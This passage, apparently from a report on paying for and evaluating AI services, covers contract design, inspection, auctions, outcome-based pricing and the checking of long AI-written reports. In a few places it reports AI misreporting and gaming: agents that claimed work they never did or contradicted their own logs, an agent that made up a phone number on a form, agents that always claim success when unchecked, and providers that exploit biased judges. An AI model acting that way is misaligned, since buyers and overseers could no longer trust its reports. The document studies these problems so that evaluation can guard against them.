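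The correction for noisy outcomes described earlier would bring the average payment back to £6.00, but the provider would have to pay £2.22 whenever the evaluator records a failure. Most contracts in this literature rule out such fines, an assumption called *limited liability*. Larger fines could lower the average payment further, but they would leave an honest provider more exposed to the evaluator's mistakes.

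### Inspecting only some answers

More accurate evaluation lowers the bonus, but the evaluation itself costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the buyer first sees a cheap signal, then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection.

In the running example, suppose the evaluator with the 20% error rate is free, and an inspection that costs £2 is always right. The buyer could inspect only the answers that pass the free check, then pay a bonus for those that are correct. The provider would earn the bonus 72% of the time with the better model and 48% of the time with the cheaper one, so the bonus would have to be £8.33.

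| Policy | Average payment | Average inspection cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never inspect | £8.22 | £0 | £8.22 |
| Inspect every answer | £6.00 | £2.00 | £8.00 |
| Inspect answers that pass the free check | £6.00 | £1.48 | £7.48 |

Saig and colleagues calculated the best such contract for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests. They assumed that a winning answer was worth $2 to the buyer. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and an inspection meant paying people to compare the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

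Under the best contract, the buyer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins the comparison. The provider then does best by using GPT-4o. The buyer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the closest alternative, which bases payment on length alone.

No real provider took part, and the calculation assumes that the provider can only choose among the three models without changing how they behave. In this data, GPT-4o mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, which made length informative. A provider that knew the contract could manipulate this signal by telling a cheap model to write shorter or longer answers.

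A second calculation used data on software bugs. The buyer first tested two of the provider's fixes and could pay to test eight more. As testing became more expensive, the best policy changed from running the extra tests after two successes to running them after two failures, and finally to never running them. The middle policy probably works because a good model rarely fails twice, so the buyer seldom has to pay for the extra tests.

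Random inspection looks even cheaper. In the running example, a buyer could inspect 1% of answers and pay £667 for each inspected answer that is correct. Payments would still average £6.00 per answer, but inspection would average only 2 pence. Inspecting one answer in a thousand and promising £6,667 would be cheaper still. There is therefore no best contract, because the buyer can always save more by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment.

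Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical. Few buyers could afford the largest prizes, and even a slightly risk-averse provider would refuse the deal. Once the answer has arrived, the buyer also has little reason to inspect it if doing so might oblige them to pay £667. If the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate in advance, or if an inspection can only reduce the payment, a best contract exists again, and random inspection can still save money in some cases.

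### Buyers who can leave

People can often cancel an AI subscription or switch providers at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can ruin a contract that would otherwise work.

Suppose the buyer in the running example needs only one correct answer and leaves once they have it. The provider then earns one bonus whichever model it uses. A success costs the provider an average of £3/0.9 = £3.33 with the better model and £1/0.6 = £1.67 with the cheaper one, so it prefers the cheaper one however large the bonus is. The same happens whenever using the better model raises the cost per attempt by a larger factor than the success rate. On one coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much.

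When the number of tasks is fixed, the contract with the lowest average payment pays a large bonus only if every task succeeds. The better model completes ten tasks in a row 35% of the time and the cheaper one 0.6%, so a perfect run is strong evidence of quality. But a buyer who leaves after the first failure never has to pay this bonus, so a provider who expects this has no reason to use the better model.

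Velasevic and colleagues propose keeping a running tally of the evidence, starting at 1. After each task, the buyer multiplies the tally by the probability of that result under the cheaper model divided by its probability under the better one, which is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for a success and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for a failure. When the contract ends, the buyer pays a fixed sum if the tally is 1 or less and nothing otherwise, so it takes four successes to offset one failure. Among contracts that make the better model worthwhile no matter how the buyer decides when to leave, this one has the lowest maximum payment.

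However, this threshold can leave honest providers unpaid. In this example, any failure in the first four tasks pushes the tally above 1, and a buyer who wants to avoid paying can leave at that moment. An honest provider's tally would exceed 1 at least 34% of the time. Raising the threshold to 10 limits an honest provider's chance of going unpaid to 10%, whatever the buyer does, but the buyer has to promise a larger sum.

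A buyer who doesn't know the two models' success rates can use a promised service level instead. They multiply the tally by 1 + λ(*s*₀ − *s*), where *s*₀ is the promised average score, *s* is the actual score and λ is a number they choose before seeing the result. With a promise of 90% and λ = 3.33, the multiplier is 2/3 for a score of 1 and 4 for a score of 0, the same as before.

Velasevic and colleagues used benchmark data to design a contract that would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable for the provider than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The contract also made Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than every other Claude model on the leaderboard. This isn't guaranteed in general, because a contract that deters a provider from using one cheap model can fail to deter it from using another that is both less accurate and more expensive.

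### An auction that checks quality

Paying for computation can also lead a provider to use more of it than is worthwhile for the buyer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes a provider whose model is right 70% of the time at a cost of $0.25, or 90% of the time at a cost of $1 with longer reasoning. The provider charges 25% above cost, and the buyer values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The longer reasoning adds $0.75 in cost and only $0.40 in value, but it raises the provider's profit from about $0.06 to $0.25. The buyer stays because the only other provider offers a worse deal.

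Their alternative is an auction. Each provider bids a quality and a price, and a platform gives the work to whoever offers the most value after subtracting the price. The platform then estimates the quality of the winner's answers, perhaps from a random sample, and sets the payment at

measured quality − value offered by the runner-up

In the example, the first provider does best to offer the quick mode at cost, which gives a net value of $1.40 − $0.25 = $1.15. The rival can offer a net value of at most $0.50, so the first provider wins and is paid $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90. Exaggerating its quality wouldn't raise this payment, which depends on the measured quality, and could only help it win work on which it would lose money.

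The auction increases the combined gain of buyer and provider from $0.80 to $1.15, but the provider takes all of the increase. The buyer's gain falls slightly, from $0.55 to $0.50, because the rival is so weak.

In simulated markets where small open models answered school maths questions, the auction raised buyers' value by 29% with ordinary models and 2.8% with reasoning models, compared with paying for computation. Providers' profits fell by 28% with ordinary models and tripled with reasoning models.

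All of this requires a quality estimate that is right on average. If the platform uses an LLM judge that overrates long answers, providers will profit from making their answers longer, just as models in training learn to exploit a grader. Most of the simulations used questions with known answers, so they don't test how the auction would handle advice. Artola Velasco and colleagues also acknowledge that bidders could collude.

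### Waiting for better evidence

Some work can't be judged well until months after delivery. The buyer can hold back payment until then, but the provider would rather be paid sooner. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019) analyses this trade-off for work whose effects appear gradually.

Suppose the evaluator with the 20% error rate is available today, while the true result arrives in a year. Paying today costs the buyer £8.22 on average. If the provider values £1 in a year at 85 pence now, the bonus for a true success must be 6.67/0.85 = £7.84. The average payment is then £7.06, so waiting is cheaper for a buyer who doesn't mind when they pay. If the provider values the later £1 at only 70 pence, the average payment is £8.57 and the buyer should pay today.

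Hoffmann and colleagues find that if the person doing the work doesn't mind risk, the best contract needs at most two payment dates. When there are two, the early payment mainly makes the job worth accepting, and the later one rewards quality based on the better evidence available by then.

A later result may also depend on events outside the provider's control. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a recession will make a project fail whatever the provider does. The two models' success rates halve to 45% and 30%, and the bonus doubles to £13.33. The average payment is still £6.00, but an honest provider now earns nothing 55% of the time instead of 10%. If there is instead a 50% chance that a boom will make any project succeed, the success rates become 95% and 80%. The bonus is again £13.33, but the average payment rises to £12.67 because the buyer pays the bonus whenever there is a boom, whatever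 the provider does.

Providers that dislike risk will want to be paid for bearing it. In the standard model used in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the best bonus for a single task is a fraction 1/(1 + *rcσ*²) of the value the work creates, where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *c* is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly, and *σ*² is the variance of the measurement noise. A noisier measurement therefore calls for a smaller bonus.

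Reputation can partly replace a bonus. Suppose the buyer pays a flat £5 for one task a month, and the provider makes £2 a month with the better model and £4 with a cheaper one. If the provider switches to the cheaper model, the buyer has a probability *d* of catching it each month and leaves for good when they do. Honesty is then more profitable if an honest relationship has more than a 1/(1 + *d*) chance of lasting another month. Reputation is therefore less effective when quality is harder to observe, since this threshold is 91% if the buyer catches the switch 10% of the time, but 98% if they catch it only 2% of the time.

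In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) similarly finds that stronger verification makes high effort easier to sustain in a model of long-lived AI agents. If the buyer pays for success without checking it, the agent in this model always claims success. Su also ran 240 trials with real language models and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on their success. The other contracts in this section don't rely on such an effect, because they reward the company that chooses the model.

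### Paying for the part that can be measured

A bonus may improve one part of the work and make another worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Similarly, a factory that pays workers per item may get more items of lower quality.

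Their model assumes that a worker divides a limited amount of attention among tasks and is willing to do some work without a bonus. Suppose a consultant is willing to spend ten hours without a bonus on a report containing facts, which the client can check, and advice, which the client can't. The report's value is the hours spent on facts multiplied by the hours spent on advice. For a fixed fee, the consultant is happy to spend five hours on each, giving a value of 25. If the client adds a bonus for accurate facts, every hour spent on advice costs the consultant part of the bonus. The consultant may work 14 hours instead of ten, but spends all of them on facts, so the report's value is zero.

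In such cases the best contract is a fixed fee, even if the worker doesn't mind risk and the client can measure the facts perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can measure how late the work is, but not how careful it is or how helpful the contractor's advice is. Commercial builders' contracts often include such clauses, probably because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better.

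The result is less extreme if effort on one task makes the other easier. If checking the facts helps a model give better advice, a bonus for accuracy may improve both. Another remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another for a fixed fee.

A fixed fee is less reassuring when the seller is an AI company. A teacher on a fixed salary may still care about creative thinking, but an AI company paid a fixed fee saves money whenever it uses less computation. The company no longer has a reason to neglect advice in favour of facts, but it still gains by skimping on both. A fixed fee therefore works only if the provider has something else to lose, such as future business.

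Delay can divert effort in the same way. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) studies bankers who bring in new business and check it. Their employer sees the new business at once but learns only over time how carefully they checked it. Paying immediately for new business encourages carelessness, which is one argument for deferring bonuses. An AI provider that is paid when it delivers a strategy memo has a similar reason to make the memo look good at delivery.

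### Outcome-based pricing in 2026

Some companies already charge for results instead of tokens. According to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, Amazon's 2026 guidance on AI agents encourages this, and a recruiter might pay one amount for each candidate successfully screened and another for each hire. A hire is easy to count, but the employer may need a year to find out whether it was a good one.

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 when its AI agent, Fin, resolves a customer's problem. It charges at most once per conversation, and nothing if the customer asks for a human. A problem counts as resolved if the customer says the answer helped or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance", which includes people who give up. Fin's marketing page *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* says that Fin counts only problems "confirmed solved", but Fin's billing terms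 also count conversations that customers leave without confirming this.

This definition weakens the incentive to use a better model. Suppose the better model solves 90% of problems and the cheaper one 60%, and half of the customers with unsolved problems leave quietly. Intercom would charge for 95% of conversations with the better model and 80% with the cheaper one. The better model would bring in about 15 cents more per conversation, compared with 30 cents if only real solutions counted. If the better model cost 20 cents more per conversation to run, the cheaper one would be more profitable.

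Intercom has also broadened what it sells from resolutions to "outcomes". An outcome counts when Fin completes an action the buyer configured, which can include collecting information and then handing the customer to a human. This may be what the buyer wants, but it measures whether Fin finished the procedure, not how well the customer fared. For sales enquiries, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a prospect as suitable and $0.99 when it doesn't. The buyer sets the criteria, but Intercom still earns $9 more whenever a doubtful case is classified as suitable.

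In the theoretical contracts, the buyer chooses the payment rule and can rely on the measurement, whereas here the seller sets the price and defines success. Velasevic and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts require a buyer with enough bargaining power, or a group of buyers acting together. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only buyers with considerable market power will be able to negotiate payment by outcome.

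A buyer with that power could ask for a refund whenever a customer returns with the same problem within a week. The buyer could also contact a random sample of the customers who left without saying whether the answer helped, and pay for those conversations according to the share that Fin had solved.

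## How should a report that mixes facts, forecasts and advice be evaluated?

No single test suits every claim in a long report that mixes facts, forecasts and advice, so the evaluator first has to split the report into parts. Suppose a company in Leeds that makes electric cargo bikes asks a model whether to start selling them in Denmark. The model returns 40 pages containing about 400 factual statements, 12 forecasts, and a recommendation to sell through a Danish distributor instead of opening shops.

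| Part | Example | Test | When the result arrives | What the test can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | "Denmark's standard VAT rate is 25%" | Compare the claim with reliable sources | Minutes or hours | Whether the report left out something important |
| Forecasts | "Danish demand is likely to grow strongly" | Restate it with a probability and a date, then score it | On the date, here mid-2028 | Whether a single good score was skill or luck |
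| Recommendations | "Use a distributor instead of opening shops" | Ask independent experts to judge the reasoning | Days | What the shops would have earned |
| Clarity and taste | The summary, the charts and the tone | Quiz readers about the content, and ask what they prefer | An hour or so | Whether the content is true |

The company could partly check the report's clarity by having five managers read it and then write down its estimate of what the first year in Denmark would cost. If three of them get the figure wrong, the report is unclear, even if they enjoyed reading it. Whether the tone suits the company is a matter of taste, and a vote among the report's readers is enough to settle it.

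The evaluator can also test whether the recommendation depends on the evidence. They could tell the model that distributors take 60% of the sale price instead of 30% and ask for the report again. If the advice and its stated confidence stay the same, the distributors' share probably had little effect on the advice. The test can't show which choice would earn more.

### Turning a vague sentence into a forecast

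"Danish demand for cargo bikes is likely to grow strongly over the next few years" is almost impossible to prove wrong. If a trade association publishes annual sales figures, the model could instead write:

*There is a 70% chance that cargo-bike sales in Denmark will be at least 10% higher in 2027 than in 2026. The association's first published figure for each year decides the answer. If either figure is missing on 30 June 2028, the question is annulled.*

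The model should give a numerical probability with each forecast so that evaluators don't have to interpret words like "likely". If a report says sales will likely grow and they don't, the Brier penalty is 0.36 if the evaluator reads "likely" as 60%, but 0.72 if the evaluator reads it as 85%.

The evaluator can't learn much about the model from twelve forecasts, especially because forecasts about one market tend to fail together, for instance in a recession. Combining forecasts from many reports on different markets would be more informative.

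### Checking the facts

A source can support a false claim. The report might cite a blog for the number of cargo bikes sold in Denmark last year, and the blog might give that number but be wrong. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long AI-written reports, therefore gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the wider evidence does. Its checker must not count a page that fails to load as evidence against the claim.

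*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) compares each claim only with its cited source, and scores it 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) also checks statements without a citation, which it labels Right, Wrong or Unknown. The second method suits the Danish report better, because a model can avoid a citation check by not citing anything.

Some factual claims are about the model's own work. If the report says its author surveyed 30 Danish bike shops, the evaluator has to check the log of what the agent did. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on research directions supplied by scientists. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

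Checking claims is hard even for experts. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked AI-written reports on their own subjects. The claims they checked included 143 hidden test claims, 120 of which contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every test claim would have scored 84%, so they must have accepted many of the planted errors.

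The specialists were much more accurate when they reviewed an AI checker's verdict and evidence, reaching 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three, with a stronger checker each time. In the first round, the checker helped them correct a mistake on 22.4% of the test claims and misled them on 2.8%.

Huang and colleagues also compared automated checkers, including their own, DeepFact-Eval.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
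| --- | --- | --- |
| Four older systems, which mostly rely on short passages from search results | 52.5–58.5% | Negligible |
| Best general-purpose research agent | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, one claim at a time | 87.2% | Not reported |

About 60% of the claims in this test were supported, so a checker that accepted everything would have done at least as well as the four older systems. DeepFact-Eval may have had an advantage because the specialists had revised the reference labels after reading its arguments. But GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer checkers are probably more accurate.

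The reference labels can be wrong too. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels. Huang and colleagues then reviewed the disagreements and put its accuracy at 94.7%. The same kind of review on Factcheck-Bench raised the figure from 82.0% to 93.0%. Some disputed labels didn't match the evidence, and some claims were too vague to have a clear answer. But reviewing only the disagreements can't lower the score, because it misses cases where the checker and the label are both wrong. The true accuracy may therefore be somewhat below the revised figures.

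Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the DeepFact test were unsupported. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose important and risky claims, and "unsupported" includes claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted, so the 27% is not an error rate for typical AI-written reports.

### How many claims to check

To estimate the error rate of the whole report, the company has to choose claims at random. Suppose it checks *n* of them and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the claims were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

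*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 5%, *n* is 59. If all 59 sampled claims are correct, the company can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the report's claims are wrong. If it finds an error or two, it needs a larger sample to reach the same conclusion.

| Errors found in the sample | Checks needed to show that under 10% are wrong | Under 5% | Under 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 149 |
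| 1 | 46 | 93 | 236 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 313 |

The company should fix the sample size before it starts checking, because the guarantee fails if it keeps adding claims until the result looks good. The table is slightly too cautious for a report with 400 claims, since the evaluator never draws the same claim twice. Random checks also give the provider a reason to take care over every claim, because any of them could be checked.

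An error rate gives every mistake the same weight, though. A wrong date for a trade fair hardly matters, but a wrong import duty could make the plan unprofitable. It seems best to check every claim the recommendation depends on, perhaps 25 of them, and a random sample of the other 375.

An automated checker can reduce the work, but its error count can be misleading. The published figures imply that DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 rejected about 8% of supported claims and accepted about 20% of unsupported ones. If 20 of the report's 400 claims are wrong and the same rates apply, the checker would flag about 47 claims, of which 16 would be real errors and 31 false alarms, and it would miss the other four errors. Using its count as the number of errors would give an error rate of 12%, when the true rate is 5%. A person who reviews the 47 flagged claims can remove most of the false alarms, and checking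 a random sample of the unflagged claims gives some idea of what the checker missed.

These rates will differ for claims about Danish retail, so the evaluator should measure them on similar material. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI answers about the news, adjusted its checker to match experts on about 200 labelled claims and used about 300 others for evaluation. Its experts judged each claim as of the date the model wrote it, which would matter if a tax rate changed a month later.

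### Testing today's judges against later results

The company can't wait until 2028 to decide about Denmark, so it has to rely on opinions of the recommendation. But an evaluator can find out later whether such opinions were useful. The evaluator could ask human experts and LLM judges to grade several hundred market-entry reports, keep the grades sealed for two years, and then compare them with the forecasts' scores and the companies' sales. If highly graded reports did no better than the others, the grades are a poor guide to which advice to follow.

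Sales figures would come only from companies that entered the market. If most of them entered because their report got a high grade, there would be few poorly graded reports to compare. *rTaste* (2026) avoided this problem in a study of research planning. Six models proposed small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold, and ranked them. A separate AI agent then attempted every experiment, including the low-ranked ones. Models that did their own reading and searching didn't predict or rank measurably better than the same models without it. Each condition ran only once, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

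The most informative study of this kind is *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025). They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out research ideas that experts had already graded, some written by people and others by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on this work and then wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores in the table are out of 10.

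| Criterion | 24 AI ideas, before | 24 AI ideas, after | 19 human ideas, before | 19 human ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but their scores then fell significantly more on all four criteria. They ended up scoring lower than the human ideas on all four, though with only 43 projects those differences could be due to chance.

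The early grades were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group were better. The correlation between an idea's early and later overall grades was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate correlation of about 0.3, but these results give no reason to trust the early grades.

The reviewers' comments suggest that the grades changed because many reviewers had assumed, before the experiments, that an idea would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the experiments, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. An expert who reads the Danish report could easily make the same mistake by assuming that the distributor will put real effort into selling the bikes.

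The later grades were also opinions. "Effectiveness" came closest to an outcome, because reviewers could compare a method's measured results with those of existing methods, but novelty and excitement were still matters of judgement. The study covered only ideas for prompting language models, and the AI-generated ideas came from a 2024 model.

These results are a reason to be careful with tests that compare LLM judges only with experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's grades for 72 AI-generated research ideas correlated at 0.59 with those of three experts, whose own grades correlated at 0.57 with one another. By contrast, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) drew on 25,139 expert ratings and found that LLM judges tracked them weakly, partly because the judges rated almost everything as acceptable. The results may differ because the newer judge is better.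 But even a judge that matched the experts perfectly would repeat their mistakes, and in the study by Si and colleagues, the experts' first impressions poorly predicted their later ones.

A test of judges also needs both good and bad examples. The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used mostly rejected the agents' two papers, as did the human experts. Since both papers were poor, a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. To test judges of market-entry reports, the evaluator would need some plans that worked and some that failed.

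### Trying the task in the real world

Another way to evaluate the AI that wrote the report is to test it on real work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for testing AI agents on a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings. People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a login screen that blocks automated clicks. Researchers read the agent's logs instead of relying on one average score. The argument is that developers can train on any task precise enough for a benchmark, and that a capable agent may fail a benchmark because of a trivial technical obstacle.

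In the first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. The whole process cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

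People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing. Apple's approval was a real outcome that the researchers didn't control, but it didn't reveal either of these faults.

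One success shows that a task is possible, but is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. An agent that publishes an app in only one attempt out of 20 has a 5% chance of succeeding the first time, so a single success can't rule out such a low rate with 95% confidence. Ten successes in a row would rule out rates below about 74%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can't reliably rank agents, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than they differ from another agent's. Exact repeats are also difficult, since the internet changes and later agents may find published solutions there.

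The bike company could run a similar test by selling 20 bikes in Copenhagen before committing to the whole country. It would quickly find out whether the report had missed a safety rule or underestimated delivery costs. But 20 sales to enthusiasts would be weak evidence about demand in the rest of Denmark.

### One total or several scores?

Suppose the company has reports from two providers. A sample suggests that 99% of the claims in report A are correct, but readers give it only 60 out of 100 for clarity. Report B gets 90 on both. If facts and clarity count equally, B scores higher, at 90 to 79.5, although it has about ten times as many false claims. If facts make up 90% of the total, A scores higher, at 95.1 to 90. The right weights depend on the buyer, so no measurement can determine them. A company with a Danish lawyer can correct legal errors cheaply and may prefer the clearer report.

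The evaluator should therefore publish the results separately and let each buyer choose the weights. On the day the report arrives, the company can have results for facts and clarity but none for the 12 forecasts. A total would look complete, but it would have to leave the forecasts out or replace their scores with a judge's guess. A single total also lets a provider make up for careless facts with pleasant prose, or put all its effort into the parts that are easiest to measure.

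*LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for documenting the use of LLM judges, similarly recommends breaking results down and recording how the evaluators tested whether the scores were valid. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) applies a stricter version of this idea to AI-written investment arguments whose returns nobody knows yet. It classifies each claim based on LLM judges' assessments as publishable, publishable with qualifications, or invalid, instead of ranking the models. By that standard, the bike company could say that most judges found the case for a distributor convincing, but not that a distributor will earn it more money.

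One drawback of separate scores is that a provider can advertise only its best one. Evaluators can limit this by deciding in advance which results they will publish. The company also has to choose one report. It could reject any report with an error in a claim that the recommendation depends on, then compare how accurate the providers' forecasts were in earlier reports, using those whose outcomes are now known. If two reports are otherwise about equally good, it could choose the clearer one.
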